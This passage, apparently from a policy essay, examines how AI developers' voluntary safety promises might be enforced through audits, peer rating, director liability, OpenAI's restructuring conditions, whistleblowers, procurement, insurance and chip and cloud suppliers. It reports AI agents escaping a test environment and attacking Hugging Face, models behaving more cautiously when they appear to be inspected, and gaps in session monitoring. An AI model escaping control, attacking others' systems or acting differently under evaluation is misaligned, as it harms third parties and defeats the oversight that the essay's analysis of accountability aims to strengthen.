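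Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific safety claims, which the developer makes and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. At OpenAI, one of the claims Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' control during internal use. That claim is specific enough to be proved false, unlike a promise of "robust controls".

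Even a good audit of this type leaves a lot unproven. A company may operate its controls exactly as described but have chosen the wrong ones. For example, its monitors might log every session but fail to detect a new kind of attack. Random samples also often miss rare events. If a company runs a million sessions and 100 have no log, a sample of 300 will probably include none of those 100, even though an agent could break into someone else's computers in a single unmonitored session.

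AI models are also difficult to audit because they may behave differently during an inspection. In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models adapted their behaviour to who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI labs. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models.

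### Could AI companies police each other?

The Frontier Model Forum is a possible counterpart to INPO for AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it was not set up to inspect or rate them, so for now it is more like the early Responsible Care than INPO. Two Accord signatories, Nvidia and xAI, were not members when Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments.

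The oil spill commission that heard Ellis also considered whether other industries could copy INPO. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission thought the oil industry resembled the nuclear industry in three ways. Each industry's reputation depended on its worst performers, its companies could not operate without the government's permission, and no government body could match their expertise.

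The points about reputation and expertise apply fairly well to frontier AI. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, led to demands for oversight of the whole industry. But US developers don't need a licence to operate, so a company that got the lowest rating from its peers could leave the forum and keep selling its models.

AI companies are also closer rivals than most nuclear operators were when INPO began. A utility could lend engineers to inspect another company's reactor because the two usually sold electricity in different areas. OpenAI is unlikely to let Google's researchers read its training records. Independent evaluators could inspect the companies instead and give the forum a rating without revealing technical secrets. Antitrust law would still be a concern, but sharing ratings is probably easier to defend than agreeing to delay a product.

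The forum could start this without a new law. Each member's evaluator could answer the same short list of questions about whether the company's controls had worked, and the forum could show the results to all the chief executives together. This would probably have some effect on a chief executive who hated coming last. But Philadelphia Electric's managers put up with INPO's criticism for more than two years, and a developer with similar managers could hold out for longer, because no US regulator can shut it down the way the NRC can shut down a nuclear plant.

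## Pressure from boards, employees, buyers and insurers

No US regulator can shut down an AI developer over its safety record, but other groups can penalize carelessness. Shareholders can sue the directors, and employees can tell the authorities about problems that managers would rather keep quiet. Customers, insurers and suppliers can change their terms or stop doing business with the company. Safety is not the main concern of most of these groups, so how hard they push for it depends on their other interests.

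### Directors and the Boeing case

Under Delaware law, which covers OpenAI and many other large US companies incorporated in the state, directors have a duty to oversee their company's most serious risks. This is often called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system for bringing critical risks to the board's attention, or if they knowingly ignore that system's warnings. Failing to prevent an accident is not in itself a breach.

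Shareholders rarely win lawsuits over director oversight. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* repeats a common description of the claim as "possibly the most difficult theory" in corporate law. But courts have become more willing to let a case proceed when the neglected risk was "mission critical", such as food safety at a food company.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. On 7 September 2021 a Delaware judge let most of the case go ahead. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), she found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no reporting system of its own for aircraft safety and had not responded properly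 to warnings, including press reports about the crashes.

The judge had not decided that these allegations were true, and she dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes. The board then agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. In this kind of case, the money goes to the company, so the passengers' families had to bring their own claims.

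Shareholders can demand certain company records before suing. In the Boeing case, the judge was willing to assume that if the company's documents contained no evidence in the directors' favour, none existed (Weil, 2021). A board that discussed safety without recording it could therefore look as if it had never discussed it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advised boards to document their oversight for this reason.

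Under the White House Accord, each company is to have a board committee that receives safety audits, which could give shareholders this kind of record. Suppose an auditor warns the committee in February that the company's monitors miss one AI agent session in 20. The committee does nothing, and in August an unmonitored agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The minutes would show that the directors had six months' warning. If the committee had never met, shareholders could argue that the board had no working system for hearing about the risk. The Accord has no penalty of its own, but it may make directors easier to sue.

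More people can now bring such a case. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors in a private company can sue too, but they are usually fewer and closer to management.

The duty is still a weak substitute for a regulator. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, describe the decision as one of several that followed a "corporate trauma", and it came two and a half years after the second crash. Directors can also satisfy the duty by reading the reports and deciding in good faith to accept a risk that outsiders would consider reckless. And if a model damages a stranger's computers without costing its developer much, the shareholders have little to recover. (They may have a separate securities claim if the company misled them about its safety.)

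### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's directors must also comply with conditions that two state attorneys general negotiated in 2025. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit, and in 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes its beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

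Unlike the Accord's signatories, OpenAI had a strong financial incentive to reach a deal. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* reports that $6.6 billion OpenAI had raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional for-profit business. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to a revised plan, and OpenAI accepted their conditions.

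Under the revised plan, the nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must consider other interests besides those of its shareholders. These are some of the main conditions:

| Condition | What would break it |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds allow | Taking that power away, but not a decision to leave it unused |
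| On safety and security, the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission | Letting profit influence the decision, which is hard to prove without internal records |
| Within a year, two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the for-profit's board | Missing the deadline |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission | Consenting without notice |
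| The for-profit reports publicly on its mission every year | Publishing no report |

California's version looks enforceable. In the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, both sides agree that a San Francisco court will settle disputes, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Unlike a signatory of the Accord, OpenAI therefore can't withdraw on its own when a promise becomes burdensome.

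The memorandum sets no penalties, so the state would presumably have to ask a court to order OpenAI to comply. Delaware's announcement mentions neither a penalty nor a court, but Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court.

The nonprofit's board could also give up the special class of shares that gives the nonprofit control. The notice rule would probably give California three weeks to react.

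OpenAI has kept its promise about separate directors, which is among the easiest to check. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, points out that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards, all except Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

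Some opponents of the restructuring saw value in the conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. It considered the most important gain to be the requirement that directors put the mission ahead of shareholders when making safety decisions.

The first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI learned from Hugging Face of the attack, which involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. The safety committee's power to halt a release was of little use because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee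 is also supposed to oversee safety during development, but the conditions don't specify how secure a test environment must be.

*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Two weeks later, California sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, rather than under the 2025 memorandum. Those laws let California challenge the testing, while most of the memorandum's conditions only govern who makes decisions at OpenAI and what they may consider.

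California might still be able to use the memorandum, in which OpenAI promised to give the attorney general "timely information about its operations". In its complaint, California accuses the company of refusing to provide details of the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. It also argues that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

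The fines would be small unless the court counted a very large number of violations. California wants $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so incidents OpenAI has admitted to, the total would be about $200,000. The state's other requests could cost OpenAI far more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

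### Employees who speak up

Employees are often the only people outside management who know that a company is ignoring its own safety rules. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, contract engineers told the regulator that operators were sleeping on duty, and the regulator closed the plant a week later.

Employees of AI companies can lose a great deal by speaking out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the law had offered him little protection.

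Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but an AI company can take serious risks without breaking any law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024. Employees who report a broken voluntary commitment may lack protection for the same reason. If a company secretly cancels an audit it promised under the Accord, for example, an employee who reports this may struggle to identify a law the company broke.

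California's SB 53 narrows the gap by making it illegal for large developers to break their own safety frameworks. It also includes protections for whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments limited who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had asked for.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a federal bill that would go further, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses or violations, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A "violation" would include a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, so the employee would not always have to identify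 a broken law.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in early November. The draft that two House members released in June also contains whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Both will expire unless they pass before the current Congress ends.

Even good protection for employees who raise concerns is hard to use. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody outside the company could prove whether this was retaliation. A company may also have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who has complained.

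A reward could make up for some of the risk of reporting. Some US regulators pay whistleblowers a share of the penalty, but this only works if penalties are large. Suppose California paid 20% of any fine under SB 53. The maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, so the reward would be at most $200,000. An employee with $2 million in shares and a 10% chance of losing them would just break even, before counting lost salary or the trouble of finding a new job. If the fine were $50 million, the reward would be $10 million, and many more people would consider reporting.

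Large rewards may attract weak claims or tempt an employee to delay reporting a small problem until it becomes expensive. A company that promises little is also less exposed to such reports, since it has fewer promises to break.

### Turning a promise into a contract

A customer can make a voluntary promise binding by putting it in a contract. Suppose a hospital group pays $10 million a year for an AI agent under a contract that requires the developer to share an outside audit of its controls by 1 March. The contract lets the group withhold $1 million for each month the audit is late. Each month's deduction would equal California's maximum fine for one violation of a safety framework, and the group would not have to persuade an attorney general to act or prove that anyone had deceived it.

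Both sides also have to be specific in the contract. The hospitals' lawyers would not accept "robust controls" without asking what the auditor will test, how much access it will have and who will see the result. A buyer can settle these questions without waiting for the whole industry to agree.

However, only a large customer can expect to negotiate terms like these, and most people accept whatever the developer offers. Customers also mainly protect themselves. The hospitals care whether the agent leaks patients' records, but they have less reason to pay for controls that stop an unreleased model from attacking a stranger. They can also waive the audit if they badly need the product.

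Governments are in a better position because they buy on a large scale and are supposed to consider the public's interests. They can also make their suppliers impose the same terms on subcontractors. US defence procurement clauses may require a contractor to find and report any use of a restricted company's products in government work, and to stop using them if ordered. A similar clause could require every AI model used in government work to have a current outside audit. In 2026, however, the Pentagon used these powers against a developer that refused to remove its safeguards.

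### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a request from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop its limits on using its Claude models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul. Anthropic's position was that Claude could not yet be used safely for either purpose, as summarised in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

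In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work. Anthropic challenged both decisions, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

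The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but ruled that its motives did not matter under this law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract.

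This fear has some basis, since a commander needs to know that software will work in a war. But the Pentagon could have addressed it by buying from another supplier. The designation also restricted what other companies could use in their work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic says its exclusion lost it billions of dollars in business.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises concerns about how far the court's reasoning could extend. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the court found it enough for the designation that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The law firm asks whether a cloud company would also be a supply chain risk if it threatened to cut off a customer for not paying.

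On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation remains in force unless the company wins.

A powerful buyer can therefore penalize a company for keeping a safety promise as well as for breaking one. Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Anthropic signed the Accord, promising the same administration robust controls on its models. Other developers can see that the government welcomes safeguards in general but may punish a company for safeguards that interfere with a particular use.

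Procurement can still be a good tool for enforcing safety, but this suggests that the terms should come from a published rule that applies to every supplier, so that one official can't change what a company has to promise in the middle of a dispute.

### What an insurer would charge for

An insurer can charge a careless developer more before any harm occurs. If a developer had a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million claim, the insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year. Outside audits that halved the risk would reduce the expected cost to $5 million, so the insurer could offer a discount large enough to pay for a $3 million audit. The nuclear industry's insurer similarly uses inspection ratings to set premiums.

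That 2% is much harder to calculate for AI. Car insurers have records of millions of crashes, but the chief executive of Hugging Face thought the attack on his company was the first of its kind. An insurer could lose a lot of money by guessing too low, but it will lose customers if it guesses too high, and the careful ones may leave first because they gain least from the policy.

AI losses may also arrive all at once. Car crashes are usually spread out over time, but a flaw in one AI model could hit many of the businesses that use it simultaneously. If 10,000 businesses each lost $1 million, their insurers would face a combined $10 billion in claims.

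An insurer can avoid these risks by excluding damage caused by AI from a policy. An exclusion can still lead the insurer's customers to put pressure on AI developers. A bank whose policy doesn't cover mistakes by AI agents will have to pay for them itself, so it has more reason to demand an audit from the developer, or a promise to cover the bank's losses.

Insurance exclusions put little pressure on a small developer. A start-up with $20 million can't lose more than that, so if its model did $500 million of damage, the victims would bear most of the loss. If the risk of such damage is 2% a year, the start-up's expected annual loss is only $400,000, so it would not pay for a $3 million audit out of self-interest.

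The largest developers, by contrast, can afford to go without insurance. A $500 million claim would be about 0.6% of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. The nuclear insurer has influence partly because plants have to carry its insurance. The Accord does not require its signatories to carry any, so a frontier developer that dislikes an insurer's conditions can pay for its own accidents instead. A law that made liability insurance compulsory would give insurers much more influence, provided they were willing to sell it.

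### Could chip and cloud companies cut off a developer?

Frontier developers depend on a few suppliers for the chips and data centres they use to train and run their models. In principle, a supplier could require developers to have a current outside audit and stop serving any that do not.

Cloud companies could impose sanctions gradually more easily than chipmakers could. A cloud company provides computing power continuously, so it could reduce a customer's capacity by 10%, then by half, before cutting it off completely. The partial reductions would be the kind of moderate sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite consider essential. Once a chipmaker has delivered its chips, it can usually only threaten to refuse the next order.

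Suppliers would lose money by cutting off AI developers. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2024, according to The Conversation, so cutting off OpenAI could have damaged that investment. Google sells cloud services to customers whose products compete with its own models. Nvidia earns more when developers train more, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a coordinated slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive proposed after the Hugging Face attack.

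Huang said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their experiments are unsafe, according to the Tom's Hardware article *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. But he did not offer to withhold Nvidia's chips. Nvidia signed the Accord, which has no provision for making sales conditional on the buyer keeping its commitments.

A supplier that refuses to serve a developer may achieve little by acting alone, because the developer can go to a competitor. Suppliers that act together risk breaking competition law. US law generally lets a company choose its customers, although a dominant company has to be more careful. But when competitors agree to refuse to deal with someone, a court may treat this as an illegal boycott, even if they say they did it for safety. If Google helped to deny computing power to a rival AI developer, it would be reasonable to suspect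 that it was trying to weaken a competitor.

Suppliers could lower this risk if each decided separately whether to require a certificate from an independent body that publishes its criteria and hears appeals. They would still have to avoid agreeing among themselves to punish a particular developer. Congress could remove most of the remaining doubt by requiring suppliers to check for a certificate, but suppliers would then be enforcing a law instead of a voluntary promise.
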